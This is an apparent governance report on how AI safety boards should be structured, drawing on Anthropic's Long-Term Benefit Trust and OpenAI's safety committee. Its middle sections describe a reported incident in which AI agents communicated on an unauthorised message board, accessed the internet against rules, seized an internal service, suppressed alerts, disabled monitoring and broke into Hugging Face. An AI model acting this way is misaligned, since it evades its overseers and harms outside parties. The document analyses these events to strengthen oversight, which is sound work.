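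Magnum presented the limit as good governance, and there is a case for it. Nine years is close to the peak that Huang and Hilary found, and Mittal had served much longer. Magnum had also complained about financial controls at the brand's charitable foundation, where Mittal was a trustee. But Magnum imposed the limit while it was in dispute with the board, and applied it immediately to sitting members. Whether it had the right to do so depends on the terms of the 2000 agreement. A safety board can avoid this argument by fixing term limits before it appoints anyone and applying any later change only to new members.

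### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has gone further than other leading developers in taking appointments away from both managers and investors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has places for five trustees, who can elect most of the directors through a single share, called Class T. The share carries no right to dividends or profits, according to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. The trustees' power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which they would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three.

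**Choosing trustees.** Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, and trustees have elected their successors since then. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Kevin Frazier calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. It could easily do both, since people the founders trusted chose the trustees who followed.

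**Terms.** Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, according to Anthropic's public description of the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis (loops, 2026), still cited that description in October 2026. The weaker board in the table also has short renewable terms, but the trust has no outside appointer to exploit them, so the danger comes from the trustees themselves. If a simple majority decides, three allied trustees can drop the other two within a year without giving a reason, and can then replace the directors the trust elects. Staggered five-year terms would slow them down.

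**Vacancies.** Anthropic's trust has often had empty seats. By April 2024, two of the five original trustees had left because of their other work: Jason Matheny to avoid conflicts with the RAND Corporation's policy research, and Paul Christiano to take a government job. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson later finished their terms, as Anthropic noted when it announced a new trustee. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original group. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Christopher Stubbs filled one of two open seats when he joined in October 2026. For about two months before he joined, three trustees held powers designed for five.

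A vacancy on the company's own board had a larger effect. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's board seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. As loops reconstructs it, this left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. The trust therefore lacked its majority for more than four months, although nobody had taken it away. A designer can prevent this by setting a deadline for filling seats and naming someone to fill them if the deadline passes.

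Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which condenses an Associated Press report, says the trust elects three of the seven directors outright and nominates a fourth. Nobody can appoint or remove that fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. This gives the trust less power than most accounts do, since they credit it with four directors. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but KSL reports that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt. The trust is meant to check the founders, yet its power over the board lets a founder help vet the deciding director. If the committee withheld its consent for long enough, the board could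 return to an even split of three and three.

The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes. If they can't reach a majority, the votes generally follow those of ordinary stockholders, and selling more ordinary shares doesn't dilute the founders' voting power, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Anthropic says it chose this arrangement because the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

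Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Nobody could then replace a majority of directors at one annual election. Large US companies have mostly abandoned staggered terms because they make directors less responsive to stockholders, but that is an advantage for a board that has to resist stockholder pressure.

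Anthropic's seven founders can dissolve its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) if they all agree and a majority of voting stockholders supports them (Head Topics, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). Before the company went public, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic called the trust an experiment when introducing it in 2023, and said it wanted an override so that it could correct mistakes without the trustees' consent. It also planned to require larger majorities for an override as the trust grew more powerful. Its prospectus gives a similar reason for planning for the end of the trust's special share, which is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". These reasons have some merit. Trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and without an override, the company would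 be stuck with them if three began to act foolishly or dishonestly.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School objects that the founders could use the override in the kind of dispute the trust was created for. If the trustees wanted to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Employees have influence because they own a great deal of stock and hold a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters.

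How likely this is depends mostly on the founders. Requiring all seven to agree is a safeguard, since one dissenter can save the trust. But the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, so they may well agree in a crisis. The threat of a vote may be enough, because trustees who know they can be abolished have a reason to choose directors the founders will tolerate.

A better override would be slow and public. It could require six months' notice and written reasons, and the charter could suspend it during any dispute over a particular model, just as the amendment clause described earlier suspends changes to the board's powers. The company could still get rid of bad trustees, but not good ones the week before a launch.

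The trust is harder to assess because the agreement that governs it was not public in early October 2026, and neither was a separate voting agreement that it appears to have joined. The voting agreement might, as loops points out, require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. The company must warn the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which should give the trustees time to act through the directors they elect.

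Electing directors gives the trustees only indirect influence over a release. According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for the directors to decide whether a dangerous model is released. If the trustees disagreed with a release, they could advise against it or replace directors. Replacing directors is nearly as drastic as dismissing a chief executive, so the trustees may hesitate to do it. OpenAI's SSC, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

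Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and a charter could give it the power to delay a release. Its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both appear to hold seats that the trust controls, so this power would extend the trust's independence to the decisions that matter most. But two members are too few, because they can deadlock, and one recusal would leave a single person in charge.

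### Pay and shareholdings

Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no stake in the company and are paid only for their time and service, according to Quartz. This is a good model for a safety board, though its designer also has to decide who can change the pay.

A large fixed fee can be safer than a small one that the developer reviews every year. Suppose a member earns $100,000 a year from the board. If a separate fund holds the money for the whole five-year term and cannot reduce it, the member has nothing to gain by pleasing the developer. The fund should also pay out the rest of the term if anyone removes the member without proving one of the listed grounds. Someone forced out after two years would then still receive $300,000, which would make it easier to risk removal. Very low pay limits the board to people who are already rich or whose employers have their own reasons for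 wanting them there.

In Gujarat, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy, but a safety board's judgments have no agreed correct answer to measure accuracy against. Paying members for each problem they find would encourage them to exaggerate, and paying them when releases are on schedule would be worse.

Members should own no shares in the developer or in its rivals, which could gain if it is delayed. They can keep broad investment funds, even though many of these will hold shares in a company as large as Anthropic. If a member has $1 million in such a fund and the developer makes up 2% of it, a 5% fall in the developer's share price costs the member only $1,000.

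Insiders have far more money at stake. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its stock when trading began in November 2026, according to Head Topics, or about $44 million each on average. A delay that cut the share price by 1% would cost the average employee about $440,000. Holdings vary widely, and many employees may care more about safety than about money. Still, this financial incentive is a strong reason not to give employees the final vote on a committee that judges releases. The founders, whose stakes exceed $20 billion each, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but each would still have more than $4 billion that depends on the share price.

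A board member can have a financial conflict through a charity's shares as well as their own. The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors make up the SSC, owns 26% of the company. Even directors with no shares of their own might worry that a long delay would shrink the money available for grants.

### Outside jobs and overlapping boards

Members of a safety board usually have other work, and banning it would exclude most of the people worth appointing. The charter therefore has to distinguish jobs that only take up time from those that create a conflict of interest.

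Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's own board, which is often their most important outside job. The overlap keeps the Foundation informed about the company's plans, but directors may later have to decide, on behalf of the charity, whether to overrule a launch they backed at a company meeting. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

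The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, so it could reduce the overlap between the two boards at any time. The two exceptions to the overlap are Kolter and Christiano, who joined on 9 September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Observers are a good compromise for a safety board because they hear the company's plans without having approved them.

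In July 2026 OpenAI appointed directors whose companies are also its customers. It is hard to predict how this conflict of interest would affect their decisions. A customer waiting for a better model has a reason to oppose a delay, and it may not want to annoy a supplier it depends on. But it would also suffer if an unsafe model leaked its data or damaged its systems. A customer's executive could therefore be a useful adviser on how companies deploy models, and even a fairly strict judge of some risks. The developer should disclose the size of the contract to the board, and the executive should not vote on products the customer is waiting for.

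### Recusal

Recusal is for conflicts that affect only some decisions. Christiano's recusal in his government job covers every model evaluation, so nobody has to argue about whether a particular evaluation is related closely enough to OpenAI to require it. A narrower recusal would have let him do more for the government, but he would often have had to decide for himself whether it applied.

A charter should list the matters that require recusal and let the other members rule on unclear cases. A recused member should stay out of both the discussion and the vote, since a respected specialist can persuade colleagues without voting. The board can still ask a recused specialist factual questions.

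Recusals can also weaken the board's powers. Suppose the professor and the security researcher both withdraw from the decision on the monitor. If an order needs a majority of all five seats, all three remaining members must agree, so each recusal has the same effect as a vote for release. Under the model delay clause the problem is worse, because extending an order takes four members and only three are left. Counting only eligible members would stop recusals from counting against an order, but might leave one or two people to make a grave decision. It is better to appoint alternates in advance, with the same security clearance and conflict rules, to replace recused members.

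### Cooling-off periods

In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the LTBT to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn reports no gap between the two roles. Trustees help choose the directors who supervise the company's executives, including Cuéllar in his new role.

Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee, and he may be very good at the new one. But the remaining trustees now know that a senior job at the company is a possible next step, and most people would sometimes think about that when criticising those who might offer it. With a two-year cooling-off period, he could not have started until August 2028.

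Such a rule is expensive for members in a small field. Suppose a job at the developer would pay a member $1 million a year more than any alternative, and the member has a one in five chance of wanting it. A two-year ban costs that member $400,000 in expectation, or four years of the board pay suggested above. Some good candidates will refuse to serve on those terms. The fund could offset some of the loss by paying members part of their fee during the cooling-off period, and the ban could exclude jobs with no link to the developer's business, such as ordinary university posts.

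Members who move between rivals raise a different worry, because they may carry secrets or old loyalties. Christiano left the LTBT in April 2024 and joined OpenAI's overseers 29 months later, so a two-year ban on moving to a rival's board would not have stopped him. A five-year ban would have stopped him, but the SSC might then have struggled to find anyone with comparable experience. A ban of two years for the developer and one year for its rivals seems a sensible starting point. The most important secrets, such as unfixed security holes, usually lose much of their value within a year, and a duty of confidentiality can cover the rest.

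The same rule should apply to people moving onto the board. An engineer who left the developer last month would be judging former colleagues and perhaps their own work. Christiano left OpenAI's staff more than five years before he joined the SSC.

### Changing the board in the example

The developer with the five-member board can hand future appointments to an outside body without dismissing the present members. It can have them draw lots for terms of one to five years. If the public health lawyer draws the one-year term, the outside body will fill her seat first.

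The professor has to choose between the developer's grant and the board seat, unless another funder replaces the grant. The security researcher can stay because the conflict covers only decisions about the monitor. The engineer can also stay, but should withdraw when the board examines the personal conduct of the head of research. Two alternates should be ready to stand in for the security researcher and the engineer.

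At $100,000 a year for each member, five years of fees come to $2.5 million, which the developer pays into the fund before the first meeting. That is 5% of what a single delay cost in the earlier example. Alternates and payments during cooling-off periods would add to the cost, but persuading the chief executive to give up the power to appoint members will probably be harder than funding the board.

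## Securing information, staff and contact with employees

The example board's members no longer owe their seats or pay to the chief executive, but they still depend on his staff for nearly everything they know about the company. Giving the board stronger powers can make it harder to get information, since a developer has more to lose by being frank with a tough board.

### Access rights and how they fail

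A developer can comply fully with most access rights and still leave its board uninformed. This can happen unintentionally, because busy engineers tend to send the tidiest version of what they have.

| Right | How it can become hollow | Wording that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test results | The developer picks which results to send | The board's staff draw their own sample from the full set |
| Prompt incident reports | The clock starts only when executives decide that an event is serious | The clock starts when any employee or alarm records an event on a fixed list |
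| Use of internal models | The board gets only the public version, or too little computing time to test it properly | The charter covers models never meant for release and states a minimum amount of use |
| Private interviews | The developer supplies a list of approved employees | The board may speak to anyone, without a manager present |
| Its own budget | The developer approves the money each year | The developer pays several years' money in advance |
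| Technical staff and lawyers | The developer lends its own employees | The board hires, pays and dismisses them |
| Outside tests | The developer sets the tester's questions and dates | The board sets them, and the developer may object only on security grounds |

The developer will sometimes have a good reason to hesitate to share information, for example if a test result contains instructions for making a weapon. The board's staff can read such material on the developer's premises, on a computer that cannot copy it. If the two sides still disagree, the appeal panel from the delay clause can settle it. Until it does, the file is incomplete and the board's 14 days to decide do not begin, so the developer gains nothing by stalling.

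### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these rights because OpenAI has published an unusually full account of what its staff noticed. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
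| 27 June | A security alarm led responders to a cyber test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems; OpenAI did not notice |
| 17 July | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
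| 19–20 July | A new alarm led staff to connect OpenAI's agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

It is not publicly known when the SSC first heard about any of this. On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson said that the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's (2026) incident notice of 21 July includes the same statement, but the company updated the page on 29 July, so it doesn't prove that the committee was involved from the first day. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. The committee could not have learned of the attack itself before 20 July, because OpenAI's management did not yet know about it.

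If a 24-hour reporting rule had covered any forbidden internet access, the SSC would have heard in late May, about six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and again by 6 July, the day before the tests resumed. A rule that covered only "serious" incidents might have produced no report in May, since the people who saw the activity did not understand what it meant.

The information also failed to spread within the company. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July shutdown did not know the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. A board that relied on those leaders for briefings would have known no more than they did, so its staff need to be able to search the incident records themselves. Someone who had read both the May and July entries might have asked whether it was safe to restart,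 although it is easy to be confident about this in hindsight. In June, the same person would have seen a log full of alarms, most of which probably did not lead to any finding.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Its monitors now alert researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its summary of the new rules does not mention the SSC. A charter could require the developer to send severe alerts to the board's staff at the same time as to its own engineers. This would take almost no extra work and would not depend on an executive's judgement.

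The board may also need help seeing how different risks fit together. After the reported changes to OpenAI's preparedness team, Constantin wrote that separate people were responsible for biological and cyber risks and that no single team had the whole picture. OpenAI replied that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. A board could ask her for a combined assessment, but it would depend on one manager's summary unless its own staff could also question the specialists.

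### Forty hours a month

Suppose each of the five members gives the board eight hours a month. If the file for a model release takes 25 hours to read and all five read it, the reading will use all their board time for more than three months, before they have discussed anything.

| How the board reads the file | Members' hours | Left from 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All five read everything | 125 | −85 |
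| Each member reads a different fifth | 25 | 15 |
| Staff read everything and write a three-hour summary for all five | 15 | 25 |
| All five read the summary, and each also reads a fifth of the file | 40 | 0 |

Dividing the file among members saves time, but then nobody sees how its parts connect. A summary by the board's own staff is better, provided that members spend some of the time saved checking it against the original. The model clause allows 14 days, in which the members have only about 20 hours between them. Working from the summary takes 15 of those hours, which leaves each member one hour to meet, ask questions and decide. Members should therefore agree to work extra hours in any month with a release.

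Incidents add to the reading load. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack was 37 pages long and an outside analysis was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside analysts had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they did not fully trust.

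Two full-time technical staff would give the board about 300 hours a month. Both could read the whole release file in 50 of those hours and spend the rest repeating tests, interviewing engineers and following up alarms. The board also needs its own lawyer, because the developer's lawyers owe their duties to the developer. If each of the three costs $500,000 a year and outside tests and computing cost another $1 million, the total is $2.5 million a year. That equals five years of fees for all the members in the example, so a designer with a fixed budget may do better to pay for staff than to add a sixth or seventh member.

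### Does the SSC have staff?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of oversight staff, although the OpenAI Foundation had already hired people to make grants and run its operations. The committee might have help that OpenAI has not disclosed. Kolter said in court that the committee had asked for more data before approving models, which suggests that someone reads the files closely.

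OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The contract that implements this is not public, and Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant". Engineers lent to the SSC would know the company's systems well, but they would return to managers whose decisions they had been checking. Giving the committee money to hire its own staff would be safer.

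Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to play down oversight. But a nonprofit whose chair sees it mainly as a grantmaker is less likely to hire inspectors.

The main known change since then is that Christiano has joined the committee. He brings technical knowledge it badly needs, but as a member he can't spend weeks reading files for the others, as an employee could. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's funding and personnel, along with its access to the company's technology. Those figures would settle what resources the committee has more easily than further argument would.

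### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators can supply some of the expertise a board lacks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has worked with OpenAI on increasingly open terms. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 of free use of its models to analyse the records. They spoke at some length with nine researchers and could request data, but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's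 systems themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the terms. The investigators stated that the report noted every redaction important to their conclusions.

The investigators' experience shows why a board should choose its own sample. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, a set they noted was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could use its models to ten times the original level and lifted a safety filter that had been interfering with their work. Nothing suggests that OpenAI acted in bad faith, but the investigators needed its cooperation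 at every step, and a less willing developer could have stopped them without openly refusing anything.

The larger limit was the scope Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI, which was to study what the agents did and why. It excluded what an oversight board would most want to know: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its security, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Senator Richard Blumenthal also asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had restricted the information available to the investigators (Blumenthal (2026)). Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI was forthcoming within the agreed scope, so the scope itself deserves more attention.

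Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but any evaluator who needs another invitation has a reason to be gentle, much like an auditor who hopes to keep a client. If the safety board had the right to send evaluators in, the evaluators would not need the developer's goodwill to return.

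On 12 September Sam Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already made a comparable pledge, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire analyses models' inner workings. All four groups can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems.

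Under the terms Apollo has published, six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. They will test claims such as the claim that training did not reward models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. These terms are clearly better than the ones METR had in June.

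Contact with employees is more restricted. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR, the US public radio network. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The confirmation rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but the approval rule is likely to deter the employees with the most awkward things to say. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

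By early December, OpenAI had signed agreements and begun a pilot, but it was too soon to judge the results. If Apollo's four months began when it signed, they will end in mid-March 2027. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October share filing that the company would bring in embedded evaluators even if rivals did not, but would take other steps to slow development only alongside the rest of the industry. In mid-November NPR still described Anthropic's programme as something the company had said it would set up.

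None of these evaluators works for a safety board, but a board could hire them. It would then choose the questions and receive the draft before the developer requested any redactions, even if the public later saw a shorter version.

### Resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at the nuclear power plants it licenses. These resident inspectors have offices at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it without an appointment. Plant staff are not allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC moves its inspectors to other plants after a limited number of years so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect.

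| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days | Four months | Years |
| Who settles the questions | OpenAI and the investigators | OpenAI and Apollo | The regulator |
| Contact with staff | Nine researchers, on request | An approved list; others only after involving OpenAI | Anyone at the plant |
| Power to act on a finding | Publish, with OpenAI's redactions | Publish, after OpenAI's redaction requests | The regulator can order changes or a shutdown |

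An inspector who is there every day learns what normal work looks like and can notice when it changes. Such an inspector might have noticed an agent's forbidden internet access in May. But inspectors on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years while the NRC had inspectors at the plant.

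Rotation is also harder in AI. An inspector who moves between nuclear plants brings useful skills and few important commercial secrets, but one who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would know things that either company would pay a great deal to learn. A board with two technical staff could instead post both at the developer for two-year terms that begin a year apart. Each would spend the first year with an experienced colleague and the second training a newcomer. They could then return to the board's office, and the cooling-off rule for members should apply to them too.

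The board lacks the NRC's legal authority, so its inspectors' rights would rest on a contract. The developer might rather pay damages than admit them at a bad moment. Tying access to the delay power gives the developer more reason to admit inspectors, because a model's file is incomplete if they cannot do their work.

### Employees who see the problem first

Employees may know about a danger long before it appears in a test report. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the attack to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule, and OpenAI added no new security measures. The newspaper saw the messages, but the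 account of what followed comes from the workers. It is unclear whether their warning reached the SSC. If employees can raise a concern only with the executives responsible for the schedule, those executives decide whether the board hears about it.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October shows how difficult this can become. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni had also worked on it, and Wang managed safety programmes. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the attack or to METR, and it has not disclosed the specific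 grounds.

The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but would not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI objected to her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. In their letter of 8 October to the SSC and two other bodies, Korbak and colleagues added that she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. They said he had senior support for this work and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

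They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving evaluators less access. OpenAI signed the November agreements, including METR's, so it did not end outside evaluation. The restrictions on contact with employees are closer to what they feared, but there is no evidence that the dismissals caused those restrictions.

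Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and people who have lost their jobs tend to judge their own conduct favorably. An SSC with its own lawyer and access to the relevant messages could compare the two accounts. Its review might help OpenAI as much as the employees, since it could find that the dismissals were justified. Whichever account is right, employees who believe a colleague lost his job for talking to METR will be more careful about doing so themselves.

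### A protected channel to the board

Employees, former employees, contractors and evaluators should have a channel to the board's own lawyer that runs on equipment the developer doesn't control. Before anyone needs the channel, the developer should confirm in writing that giving the board confidential information never breaches company policy. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and employees shouldn't have to guess what they may share at such a time. Whistleblower law may protect some of them, but few will risk their careers on their own interpretation of it.

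A source is hard to keep anonymous when only a few people know what the source reported. If five engineers saw a test fail and the board asks about that test the next morning, their manager can narrow the source to those five. The board's staff can hide the source by asking about several similar tests together, or by waiting for the next routine inspection if the danger is not urgent.

Regular interviews also help hide which employees asked to speak to the board. Suppose the board interviews ten employees chosen at random each quarter, along with two who asked to speak. A manager who learns all 12 names and guesses that a particular person asked has only a one in six chance of being right. If the board met only volunteers, the manager would know that everyone on the list had asked.

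A rule protecting staff against dismissal has a similar problem. If the developer had to consult the board before dismissing anyone who had used the channel, it would learn who had used it. The rule should therefore cover everyone in the safety and security teams. The developer would notify the board's lawyer ten working days before any dismissal takes effect, and the lawyer would check privately whether the person had raised a concern. Every dismissal would wait the full ten days, so a delay wouldn't reveal who had raised one. If the developer feared a leak, it could still suspend the person's access immediately while keeping them on full pay. Under such a rule, OpenAI's SSC could have heard from Korbak, Wang and Balesni before they lost their jobs, instead of reading their letter afterwards.

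Finally, employees have to believe that using the channel achieves something. The lawyer might acknowledge each report within two working days and tell the sender within ten what the board will do about it. Some reports will be mistaken and a few malicious, and checking them will take staff time. The developer's managers may also resent employees who go over their heads. Encouraging employees to raise a problem with their manager first can reduce this resentment, but the charter should not require it, because the manager may be responsible for the problem.

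## Deciding what the board must publish

A board with its own staff and a private channel to employees will soon hold raw test results, complaints about named managers and its members' half-formed doubts. It can't publish all of this, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is strict or idle.

### Frank advice or visible oversight

If an engineer admits to the board that nobody has tested the cyberattack monitor against the newest kinds of attack, and her remark appears in published minutes, she will probably keep the next such problem to herself. Board members who expect the public to read their words may also ask more cautious questions. Secrecy protects candour, but it prevents outsiders from judging the board. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice requested a delay because its chair had to disclose this when testifying in a lawsuit,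 months after he had declined to discuss the matter.

A safety board should publish its decisions and reasons but not a record of who said what. The US central bank offers some evidence on how publicity changes a committee. In 1993 its interest-rate committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then voiced fewer objections to the chair's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that newer members conformed more but also came better prepared, and judged the second effect to be stronger. Members changed their behaviour even though the public would not see the transcripts for five years, so a delay does not fully restore candour.

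Developers also have legal reasons to publish less. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast. A developer's lawyers might respond by making the next disclosure vaguer. But California also alleges in the suit that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem, so disclosing less carries legal risk too. If the charter sets in advance what must be published and when, the lawyers have less room to decide what to disclose based on how bad it looks.

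### Four groups of records

The table gives each record a default group. The periods are judgements, and a developer whose repairs take longer may need longer ones.

| Record | Group | Timing and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, amendments, terms and pay | Published at once | Within two working days |
| Members' conflicts and recusals | Published at once | Size of each interest in broad bands; no family details |
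| Approval of a public release | Published at once | Vote, conditions and a summary of the evidence on release day |
| Order to delay a model | Published after a delay | When the board lifts it, or after 60 days if sooner |
| Formal advice and management's reply | Published after a delay | When the reply is due, 30 days after the advice |
| Full reasons and dissents | Published after a delay | 90 days after the decision |
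| Summary of an incident | Published after a delay | After the repair, and within 90 days at most |
| Full test results and unfixed security holes | Shown only to a regulator | Complete copies, without the developer's edits |
| Drafts, informal questions and notes of discussions | Kept private | The board keeps them for seven years |
| Names of employees who raise concerns | Kept private | Released only with consent or under a court order |

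**Delay orders** go in the second group because an immediate announcement could lower the developer's share price and give employees a stronger reason to fight the board. In the monitor example, the board would publish its 10 June order when it lifts the order on 1 July. If the repair took longer, the board would publish on 9 August. The board should tell the regulator the same day, and a listed company may have to tell its investors sooner than the charter requires.

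**Formal advice** should be public before the board votes on the safeguard it recommended. If the board recommends the monitor in March, publishes the recommendation in April and votes in June, readers can see that the board is judging its own idea and ask who took part in the vote. If early publication would reveal an unannounced product, the board can wait until release day. If management doesn't reply within 30 days, the board should publish the advice without a reply.

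Dissents need protection from the rest of the board as well as from the developer. A member who votes against a release should be able to publish a dissent of a few hundred words, signed or unsigned. Colleagues may remove dangerous details but make no other edits. On a board of five, the chief executive will soon work out who wrote an unsigned dissent, but anonymity may spare the member some public abuse.

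A charter can reduce disputes over regulators' access to records by requiring the board to send the third group of records directly to a named regulator every quarter, with an index of anything it has held back. In one such dispute, The Vanguard USA reports, California alleges in a complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen outside messages. The state also says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about at least 80 incidents. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

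### What disclosing a conflict achieves

Members' conflicts belong in the first group, but publishing them can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Some participants, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and had to guess the value of the coins. They earned more for accurate guesses.
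2. Others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and gave each estimator a suggested figure.
3. In one condition, the advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimators guessed high, so they had a conflict of interest.
4. The estimators learned about the conflict in only one of those two conditions.

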